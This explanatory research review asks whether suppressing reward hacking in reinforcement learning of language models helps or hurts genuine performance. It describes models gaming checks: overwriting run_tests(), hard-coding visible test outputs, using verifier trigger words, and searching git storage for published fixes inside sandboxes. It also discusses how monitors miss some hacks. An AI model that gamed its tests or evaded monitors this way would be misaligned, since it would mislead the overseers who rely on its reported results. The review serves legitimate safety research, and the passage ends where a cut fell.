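# Does suppressing reward hacking raise or lower genuine task performance?

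## What reward hacking is and how real performance is measured

A model in training is reward hacking when it earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. This happens in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure grades each attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers try to suppress reward hacking because a model that cheats in training may also cheat in use. But suppression also changes what the model practises, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it makes the model better or worse at the real task, partly because researchers compare different things.

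Much of the reinforcement learning now used to train language models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes its simplest form, in which the model writes a response to a prompt, a verifier checks the response, and the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. The verifier may compare the response with a known solution or run the code in it against tests. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, which for a coding agent can include many commands and file edits before the final program.

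A training algorithm turns these verdicts into changes in the model. The one that matters most here is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call a cornerstone of current work on reasoning. For each task GRPO samples a group of rollouts and scores every rollout against the rest of its group. That relative score is the advantage:

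A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the rollout's text more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger magnitude producing a larger change. The formula does not depend on how the rollout earned its reward.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, programming problems from the practice site Leetcode and rewarded it for code that passed the unit tests. A function called run_tests() checked the code, but the model's own code could redefine that function. A broken solution could therefore earn the reward, as a working one would, by including a new run_tests() that checked nothing. The flaw, or the behaviour that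 uses it, is called the exploit.

The proxy reward is the score used in training to stand in for success at the intended task. Genuine performance is that success itself, measured in a way the exploit cannot inflate. In the Leetcode case, it is the share of problems on which the model's code passes the real tests. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise behind training on a proxy, which is that raising a good proxy should also raise the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) asked when that premise is safe. They call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that, across the full range of randomised behaviour, this holds only in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant.

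A verifier with thin tests will produce false positives, wrong answers that it accepts. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats reward hacking as the special case in which a model actively exploits an opening, for instance by fetching the published fix from the internet. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied wrong programs that pass a weak test suite but look like honest attempts. A verifier that accepts both kinds of answer gives them the same reward.

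Suppression is any change to the environment, the reward or the training that makes hacking rarer. For example, developers can repair the tests, or penalise or discard rollouts flagged by a monitor (a classifier or model that looks for hacks). Suppression could plausibly improve skill, because closing the exploit leaves real work as the only route to reward, so updates that would have strengthened the hack now strengthen honest problem-solving. But if the model hacked mainly on tasks it could not solve, those tasks now earn no reward, and the model learns little from repeated failure. A poorly designed countermeasure may even punish correct work by mistake, in which case skill should fall. The effect depends largely on whether the model would have solved the task in the rollouts where it used the exploit.

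### Better or worse than what?

An experiment on suppression involves up to four models. The starting model is the model before the reinforcement learning being studied. The unsuppressed run trains it in an environment with an open exploit and no countermeasure. The suppressed run trains it in the same environment with some form of suppression added. The clean run trains it on the same tasks in an environment without the exploit. Wong and colleagues compare their suppressed runs with all three others, which is less common than it should be.

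In an invented example, a model is tested on 100 held-out problems, which it never saw in training, with the exploit disabled. It solves 30 before training, 22 after unsuppressed training, 36 after suppressed training and 45 after clean training. The suppressed run is 6 problems better than the starting model, 14 better than the unsuppressed run and 9 worse than the clean run. Suppression would look harmless in a paper that reported only the first comparison and harmful in one that reported only the last. If the unsuppressed run had instead reached 40, because the model learned a lot before it found the exploit, the suppressed run would still beat the starting model, but suppression would have lowered genuine performance by 4 problems.

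Only the comparison with the unsuppressed run isolates the effect of suppression, because those two runs share a flawed environment and differ only in the countermeasure. A gain over the starting model may come entirely from the training. Comparison with the clean run measures how much of the flaw's harm to performance remains after suppression. Developers can seldom make this comparison, because they would already have removed the exploit if they knew how. Experimenters can make it because they chose the exploit and can switch it off. As in the invented example, whether real results look good or bad can depend on the comparison. When Wong and colleagues penalised rollouts that a language-model judge flagged, the model ended slightly above the starting model and far below the clean run.

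*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as that of the model before training. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. For example, average vehicle speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive the way they normally do. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy brings the true reward below what the base policy achieved. Laidlaw et al. wanted a threshold that separates hacking from merely mediocre results, and the base policy's performance is a natural choice.

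This definition assumes too much for a study of how suppressing reward hacking affects skill. Under it, a model that overwrites the tests on a third of its problems would not count as hacking if it solved more of the other problems than before. Defining reward hacking by the behaviour, as earning reward through a flaw in how it is assigned, leaves open whether genuine performance went up or down.

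Chance affects all of these comparisons. A model may find the exploit early or late in training, so a difference between two single runs can be mostly luck. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with the training data in different orders. They also wanted tasks that the model could improve on without the exploit, because no form of suppression could show a gain on problems the model already solves.

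### Three ways to measure genuine performance

The training log cannot supply the measurement. Moya and colleagues split the verifier's acceptance rate into two parts:

P(accepted) = P(correct) + P(hack)

This assumes, for simplicity, that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Training pushes up the sum, which can rise while the first term falls. Moya and colleagues also prove that a run in which some accepted responses are hacks can produce the same prompts, responses and verdicts as a run in which all of them are correct, so evidence about correctness has to come from outside these records.

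The most direct way to measure real performance is to test models on held-out tasks with the exploit disabled, as Wong and colleagues do. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did something similar in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, after training an open OpenAI model in coding environments that rewarded hacking. They measured hacking on ImpossibleBench, a collection of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a pass is evidence of a hack. They measured coding skill on the original tasks, with the tests corrected. This training raised the score on one benchmark and lowered it on another, so a single test set is not enough to tell whether it helps or hurts performance.

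It is hard to disable an exploit without leaving another one open or making the task unsolvable. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes repairs to coding benchmarks that had left the reference solution within the agent's reach. Replaying the recorded exploit can confirm that it no longer works, but cannot rule out others. A live rerun of one repaired task revealed an extra copy of the protected content, which one of seven attempts had read. A repair might also make a task unsolvable, in which case a score of zero is not evidence of low skill. In one check for this problem, each model made three fresh attempts, and only one model passed, once. That pass showed that the task could still be solved honestly, but three attempts per model are too few to measure ability well.

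Even after an exploit is properly disabled, a test may understate a model's skill. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel and two other large open-source projects, in a sandbox with no network access and no later versions of the code. Nearly every model searched for the published fix, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. The models looked first in the project's recorded history, then in the raw storage of git, the version-control system, and then on the rest of the disk. Gui studied the attempts, not the scores, but the findings imply that scores will understate a model's skill when it puts effort into a search that cannot succeed instead of into the problem.

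A second approach is to keep the tasks and score solutions with stricter hidden tests. Zhang used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about 3 tests each, and scored all held-out work with an extended suite of about 105 tests per exercise. This catches wrong programs that no monitor would flag. But the larger suite also has errors, including wrong tests and wrong reference solutions. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that had earned reward in one model's training and then failed the extra tests, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Some of the others failed only because of problems with the suite. Such errors lower every model's score and partly cancel when two runs are compared on the same tests. They cancel less well if the suppressed run was also trained on rewards from the stricter suite, as Zhang's was, because the model could learn the suite's quirks during training.

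The third approach leaves the exploit open and counts hacked passes as failures. It suits agents with too many possible shortcuts to close. *The Verification Horizon* uses Clean Resolved, the share of rollouts that pass the verifier without triggering a monitor. This measure has a weakness because the same monitor also penalises hacks in training. Any hack the monitor misses counts as clean, so a model that has learned to evade it would appear more skilled.

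Counting every hacked pass as a failure can also understate real ability. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels attempted shortcuts separately from successful ones, and reports 150 rollouts that took a shortcut but also passed the hidden tests. Nearly all of these had added special branches for the visible test inputs to a routine that solved the hidden cases. Even when a model takes a shortcut, it may have been able to solve the task without it. The rule therefore tends to lower the score of the unsuppressed run, where hacks are common, and to make suppression look more helpful to skill than it was.

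Researchers could also reasonably disagree about what counts as a hack and get different scores from the same rollouts. Gui counts it as honest work when the model remembers a fix from its training data or uses anything it finds in a routine look through the project's history, but not when it recovers deleted versions from git's storage.

The way cheating is scored can change an estimate of a model's performance more than 20-fold. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half its attempts. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard rule, and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours,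 because the exclusion removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

### Lost skill and unused skill

A model that scores badly on a sound test after training may have lost the skill, because training overwrote what it needs to solve the task, or it may still have the skill but not use it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) deliberately created the second case, with models trained to perform a task well only when the prompt contains a password. Whether evaluators could bring out the skill without the password depended on their method and on how firmly training had hidden it. However, according to the paper, abilities that go missing in ordinary training may be hidden by different internal means.

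Both reward hacking and its suppression can leave a model's skills unused. A model from an unsuppressed run may keep rewriting the tests after this no longer earns reward. Under one of the penalties that Jiang and colleagues tried, honest passes fell largely because the model submitted empty solutions. An empty file shows that the model did not attempt the problem, but not whether it could have solved it. Changing the prompt or training the model briefly on clean tasks can help show whether it lacks a skill or isn't using it. A model that recovers the skill within a few updates probably had it all along, while one that needs as much training as the starting model did has more likely lost it.

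A suppressed run can fall short of the clean run even if the model has lost nothing and is hiding nothing. For example, the suppressed run may finish level with the starting model while the clean run improves. The suppressed model has then missed the improvement it could have learned from the same tasks.

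## How an open exploit changes what the model learns

Because GRPO scores each rollout against its group, rewarding a hack also changes the advantage of every honest attempt at the same task.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task. Two solve it, two overwrite the tests and four fail. While the exploit is open, the verifier gives a reward of 1 to the two solutions and the two hacks. The mean reward is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, if it is taken over the eight rollouts as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write it. Each solution and each hack gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1.0, and each failure gets −1.0. Once the exploit is closed, only the two solutions earn the reward. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43, which gives these advantages:

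| Rollouts | Exploit open | Exploit closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| 2 hacked | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| 4 failed | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Closing the exploit strengthens the push towards the correct solutions and reverses the push towards the hacks. It also raises the average advantage of the honest attempts, which were six of the eight rollouts, from −0.33 to +0.19. This average matters because training can change how often a model tries to solve the problem, even though the model cannot choose to be correct. In this group, the open exploit discourages trying because an honest attempt succeeds only a third of the time and the hack always succeeds.

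Some versions of the algorithm do not divide by the standard deviation. In these versions, closing the exploit still raises the advantage of a correct rollout, from 0.5 to 0.75.

### Two cases in which the model learns nothing

If the four failures had been hacks too, all eight rollouts would have earned a reward of 1 while the exploit was open. Every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from its two correct solutions. Closing the exploit would restore their advantage of 1.73. Suppression can help most on tasks like this, which the model hacks nearly every time but can sometimes solve.

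Now suppose that two rollouts are hacks and the other six fail. With the exploit open, the hacks get an advantage of 1.73 and the model learns to hack. With it closed, all eight rewards are 0 and every advantage is zero again, so the model learns neither to hack nor to solve the task. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find the same limit in a mathematical model of GRPO, where training cannot amplify a correct solution that the model never produces. With a perfect verifier, progress in their mathematical model is fastest when about half the rollouts are correct.

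*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that groups of rollouts with identical rewards are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. A task can start to produce differing rewards later if practice on easier tasks leads to an occasional correct rollout.

Between these extremes, correct rollouts and hacks have the same advantage while the exploit is open, but one can become more common faster than the other. Moya and colleagues derive two effects that can put hacks ahead. First, hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so a large share promotes further growth. Second, a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones may favour hacks even more. In a simplified simulation, correctness rose along with the reward when hacks started at 10% of accepted responses. When hacks started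 at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when they started at 50%, it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing the digits of a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The setup favoured hacking, because earlier training had taught the model to produce hacks as often as correct responses.

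### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied models without that preparation. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps on sums of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The sums came from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates problems with known answers, so no question had to appear twice and an exact verifier could check every answer. They set the difficulty so that both models began with roughly 20% of the sums right and reached about 90% when trained with the exact verifier. Then they planted errors in the verifier used for training and measured genuine performance with the exact version.

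They distinguish three ways training can go wrong. In a delay, genuine performance lags behind the clean run but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it improves and then settles below the clean run. In a collapse, it eventually falls, sometimes to almost nothing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new sums, with 16 attempts at each.

| Verifier used in training | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
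|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | Clean run | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | Delay | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | Delay | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | Plateau | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3 | 54.3 |
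| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did limited damage, although "delay" understates the effect in some of these runs. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind its clean run at the end of training.

Systematic rejections also only delayed learning, because the models could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common way of formatting formulas, the models stopped using that format and then learned the arithmetic. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English caused only a longer delay. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, and OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. But if a verifier rejected every answer in some subject, changing style would not help, and the model would learn nothing in that subject.

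Accepting near misses caused a plateau for the reason the eight-rollout example suggests. By about step 50, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Learning stalled because almost all rollouts then had the same reward and an advantage close to zero. The models kept what they had learned before that point, since aiming close to the right answer does not conflict with reaching it.

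Closing the exploit could be expected to recover at most the gap between each flawed run and the clean run. For near misses, that gap is 16 points in Qwen and 39 in OLMo, though both models still finished far above their starting scores. Only the "python" trigger left them worse than before training.

Giving the models 16 attempts at each sum provides some evidence on whether they had lost the skill or were failing to use it. After training with the "Certainly" trigger, Qwen solved 90.0% of the sums at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training. It could still do nearly all of the same sums, but less reliably. After training with the "python" trigger, it solved only 4.0% at least once, compared with 86.2% for the starting model. This test cannot show whether training erased the arithmetic skill or taught the model a new habit that kept it from using that skill.

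### Why one trigger word did more harm than another

Both trigger words earned the same reward, and a model could in principle have added either one without changing the rest of its answer. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly did the sum correctly. When it was "python", they learned to write a program they could not run and to make up its output. One such response gave −33.0534 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. An update makes the whole text of a rewarded rollout more likely, so the models learned the trigger together with the behaviour that usually surrounded it.

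Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. They first compute the advantage each rollout would have had under the exact verifier, written A*. The conditional advantage of a trigger t is the average of A* over the rollouts that contain it:

C(t) = sum of A* over rollouts containing t / number of rollouts containing t

In the eight-rollout example, A* is the column for the closed exploit. A phrase that appeared only in the two correct rollouts would have a conditional advantage of 1.73. A phrase that appeared in one correct and one wrong rollout would have 0.58, and a phrase that appeared only in wrong rollouts would have −0.58. A positive value means the behaviour around the trigger tends to go with success at the real task.

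To test the idea, they trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's responses. How common the phrase was at the start and the sign of its conditional advantage largely predicted the outcome.

"To the result" was common and had a conditional advantage of 0.27. The model used it at each addition but still did the sums, and its accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. This phrase comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering, which left its accuracy at 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar negative conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy. "Add the first" was rarer still, but its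 conditional advantage was positive, so it became more frequent along with correct work and caused accuracy to level off at 72%.

A developer cannot use conditional advantage to detect an unknown flaw early, because calculating it requires the trigger and an error-free verifier. It does help explain why some open exploits do much more harm than others. An exploit that a model can combine with real work may only slow or limit learning, while one that replaces real work can destroy the skill.

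Egashira and colleagues also used the exact verifier for some training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into something like delays. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, and needed the exact verifier on every second step to avoid it. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then rewarded everything, so only the exact steps still influenced what the models learned. Genuine performance can therefore recover even if the behaviour that used to earn false rewards remains.

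Making the exploit unreliable helped too. When "python" triggered the false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not adopt the exploit at all, and training went almost as well as with the exact verifier.

### A lower error rate can do more harm

These results show that a verifier's error rate poorly predicts the damage it will do. Qwen still got 82.2% correct after training with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random. The "python" trigger started with a far lower false positive rate, because the starting model seldom used the word, but training with it ended at 0.6% correct.

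In a more controlled comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted by allowing near misses on only one side of the true value. Models trained with this stricter verifier did worse than those trained with the original, and OLMo did much worse. When near misses on both sides are rewarded, a model still does best by aiming at the true value, but when only overestimates are, a model that can't hit the exact answer gets more reward by aiming too high, so training teaches it to overestimate.

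The same pattern held across three random seeds, in two other versions of the algorithm and in the larger OLMo3-32B. It held only partly for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. That model never wrote "python", so the trigger did no harm. But accepting near misses caused a collapse at most of the tolerances tested, probably because the model could already get close to the answer and gained nothing from being rewarded for it. The errors were artificial and the task was simple arithmetic, so the experiments show what can happen and why, but not how often it happens with real verifiers.

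### Why random errors are less harmful

Earlier theory had reached a more reassuring conclusion. Rad and colleagues asked whether verifier errors only slow learning or also change where it ends. Their answer depends on Youden's index, a measure of how well a test separates two groups:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. J is the first rate minus the second, so a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6. With this verifier, a correct rollout earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one earns 0.3. Subtracting the group mean from each reward leaves the difference at J, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives the gap between their expected advantages.

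If J is above zero, correct answers have a higher advantage on average and the model improves. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. In theory, any positive J eventually leads to the same performance as a perfect verifier, though halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors and found that the model switched between improving and getting worse at J = 0, as predicted.

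Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found considerable tolerance for incorrect test results. They trained Qwen3-8B on the short Python exercises of MBPP and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of rollouts, which flips the sign of each advantage in the group. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the original, so it keeps the correct sign as long as p is below one half. Late in training, the average score was within 1 percentage point of the run without reversals at error rates up to 20%, and about 2 points below it at 30%. The uncertainty was larger than these differences, and at 20% the true loss could have been nearly 3 points.

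The tolerance for verifier errors has limits. Reversing results for individual rollouts or tests was more harmful than reversing whole groups, because it changed the ranking within a group. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in another study when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. They also point out that many training setups penalize moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, verifier errors can lower final performance as well as slow learning, and longer training may not close the gap.

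These results differ from the collapses mainly in what they assume about the cause of a verifier's errors. Rad and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Plesner and colleagues draw new random errors each time a task comes up, and state that this does not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. In both cases, the model cannot make a wrong answer more likely to pass.

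An exploit breaks that assumption. The verifier with the "python" trigger accepted every correct answer, so its true positive rate was 1 and J could never fall below zero. If all wrong answers had been equally likely to pass, training would at worst have stalled. But a wrong answer passed whenever it contained the trigger and failed otherwise, so writing "python" earned the reward more reliably than attempting the sum, as the hack did in the eight-rollout example. Evidence that training tolerates random errors therefore does not show that it tolerates exploits, especially those that work on many tasks.

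Not every systematic error is an exploit, however. In Zhang's experiments, wrong programs that passed weak test suites did not become more common during training. Plesner and colleagues replaced real tests with judge models. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.871, against 0.900 in the clean run. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. The later decline looks like reward hacking, but they ran each judge only once and did not identify an exploit.

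### When scores rise under a meaningless reward

A bad reward can still raise a model's scores, so a rising score is not good evidence that the reward was sound. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1.

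Random rewards do not depend on whether an answer is correct, and the average advantage they produce is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so a likely token's probability can rise more in absolute terms than an unlikely token's. They argue that this lets random updates strengthen behaviors the model already has.

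One such habit was writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. The model did this in 65% of its responses before training and in over 90% afterwards. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Making it begin each response with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. Much of the improvement from random rewards may therefore have come from the model using an existing skill more often.

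Shao and colleagues also rewarded responses for containing the word "python", whether or not the answer was correct. This raised the scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models, whereas a similar reward had destroyed the arithmetic ability of the models that Egashira and colleagues trained. Conditional advantage may explain the difference. Responses containing code tended to have correct answers in Qwen2.5-Math but invented ones in the other models. A reward with the same flaw can therefore raise or ruin performance, depending on what the model already does well.

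Later work disputes the cause of the gains from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite its finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of Qwen models and argues that random rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers.

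Chen and colleagues argue that neither clipping nor contamination fully explains the gains from random rewards. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal, and they report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models. Shao and colleagues had found that random rewards usually failed to help models outside the Qwen family and sometimes made them worse. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in this and other papers, arguing that training should at least beat what better prompting can achieve without it.

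The cause of the gains is unsettled, but they are weak evidence of new skill. They largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended, where rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. In their revised 2026 abstract, Shao and colleagues themselves say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

This matters for studies of suppression because so many use the same models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models. If a Qwen model improves after an exploit is closed, it may have learned something from the repaired reward, or training may have brought out a habit that almost any reward would have strengthened. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and adding a control run with a meaningless reward. If the run with the exploit closed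 gains no more than the control, its higher score is not evidence that closing the exploit helped the model learn.

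## What decides whether a model takes up an exploit

Suppressing reward hacking can recover only the performance that a model would have lost by hacking. Its effect on skill therefore depends first on whether the model would have taken up the exploit, and how early.

### Training as a filter

On one account, reinforcement learning adds no new behaviour and only changes how often the model gives responses it could already give. The argument starts from a common training objective, which rewards accepted answers but charges the model for moving away from where it began:

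maximise: average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the policy, meaning the probabilities that the model in training assigns to its possible responses, and π_ref is the policy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy for this objective has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

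In this formula, x is the task, y is a response, r is its reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If accepted responses get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, exp(1/β), and then rescales all the probabilities. Right and wrong accepted answers therefore stay in the same proportion to each other as in the starting model.

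Suppose the starting model solves a task in 20% of attempts, hacks it in 5% and fails in 75%. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4, and the best policy solves the task 57% of the time, hacks it 14% and fails 29%. As β approaches zero, the failures disappear and the split approaches 80% solved and 20% hacked. Hacks make up a fifth of the accepted responses at every value of β.

If the verifier rejected the hacks, the best policy would solve the task 65% of the time at β = 0.5, and nearly always as β approached zero. Closing the exploit could therefore raise the solve rate on this task by at most 20 percentage points, the hacks' share of accepted responses. The formula also rules out collapse, because an open exploit could limit the model's gains but could not make a correct answer less likely than it was before training.

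Zhang's finding that wrong programs did not become more common in training fits this account. The collapses that Egashira and colleagues produced do not.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) points out that a common way of testing the account can mislead. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of responses to an easy task and 5% of responses to a hard one. None of the accepted responses to the easy task are hacks, but 80% of those to the hard task are, so hacks make up 7% of all accepted responses. If training then makes the model pass both tasks every time, without changing the share of hacks within each task, the overall share rises to 40%. Correct answers to the hard task also rise, from 1% of responses to 20%. The share of hacks in a training log can therefore grow while the model gets better at the tasks.

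### Wrong answers that many tasks share

Real training differs from the filter because it proceeds in small steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and because the model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update that makes a response more likely on one task can also make it more likely on others.

Li and colleagues studied this in a setting small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. They used 64 multiplication tasks, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and allowed any string from 00 to 99 as an answer. The model, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, began with an average accuracy of 0.441. For each task, the verifier accepted the right product and one chosen wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many tasks shared the same wrong answer, from 1 to all 64, while keeping the verifier's false positive rate constant.

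Training raised true accuracy to 0.974 when each task had its own wrong answer, but only to 0.840 when all 64 tasks shared one. With separate wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 0.13 to 0.025, so training largely removed the hack without any countermeasure. With a shared wrong answer, that share averaged 0.160 at the end of training, but the ten runs ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and the median was slightly below the starting value.

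A short calculation shows why sharing matters. Suppose a fraction u of the tasks accept the wrong answer 47, and the model passes a fraction V of its attempts on every task. If rewards are not divided by their standard deviation, answering 47 has an advantage of 1 − V on a task that accepts it and −V on a task that rejects it. If the model answers 47 equally often everywhere, the average is:

u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

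When tasks share parameters, these pushes all act on the same weights. At a pass rate of 0.6, the average push is +0.2 if 80% of tasks accept the answer and −0.4 if 20% do. Because the pass rate rises during training, a wrong answer can become more common at first and disappear later.

The calculation simplifies a good deal. If the model gives the wrong answer mostly on tasks that accept it, the tasks that reject it counteract it less. Li and colleagues also found that other interactions between tasks were about as large as this one. Their fuller formula correctly predicted the direction of the combined push from other tasks for 70% of the individual tasks they checked.

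To test the role of shared parameters more directly, they gave each task its own copy of the network. The number of tasks that accepted the same wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even when all 64 tasks accepted it, the copies reached an accuracy of 0.959.

The size of each training step also mattered. The table shows how much training at four learning rates changed the share of accepted answers that were wrong, in percentage points.

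| Learning rate | Each task has its own wrong answer | All 64 tasks share one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |

The shared wrong answer did more damage at every learning rate, but the rate decided whether hacking grew or shrank. At a rate of 0.01, even the models with separate wrong answers ended at only 0.275 accuracy. The accuracies of 0.974 and 0.840 come from cautiously choosing the smallest learning rate with nearly the highest reward. A developer could easily have chosen a larger one, because with a shared wrong answer the verifier accepted at least 99.7% of responses by the end at all four rates. With GRPO, the average increase for the shared wrong answer was 66 points.

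These differences affect how much a repair helps. Li and colleagues prepared a model with both kinds of flaw, so that every task accepted one shared wrong answer and one of its own. One repair removed the shared answer from all 64 tasks, and the other removed the 64 separate answers. Each eliminated 64 errors, so an audit that counted errors would have rated them equally. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 0.987 after removing the shared answer and 0.909 after the other repair. At 0.003, the average gap was 38 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 22 to 55. The reward stayed at 0.973 or above after either repair, so it did not reveal the difference in accuracy.

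Even without shared parameters, a gap of 6 points remained because the starting model gave one kind of wrong answer more often than the other. At the lower learning rate, sharing parameters may have added only about 2 points to the gap.

A stronger KL penalty pulled the model back towards the filter, which sometimes lowered accuracy. When each task had its own wrong answer, raising β to 0.3 kept hacks at their original share of accepted answers and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty preserved errors that training would otherwise have removed.

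Li and colleagues suggest that shared errors may explain why earlier studies disagree. The wrong programs in Zhang's study were specific to each exercise, while rewriting a test file works on any exercise. Li and colleagues have not tested this idea on language models, and their model learned its wrong answers from examples instead of discovering them.

Some evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models on Leetcode problems. In one environment, the prompt displayed a few example tests, and any program that passed them earned full reward. Among the programs that passed only these examples, ordinary faulty solutions were common at first and obvious hard-coding of the displayed outputs was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. Unlike a particular bug, which helps on one problem, hard-coding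 helps on all of them.

### When honest work seldom earns reward

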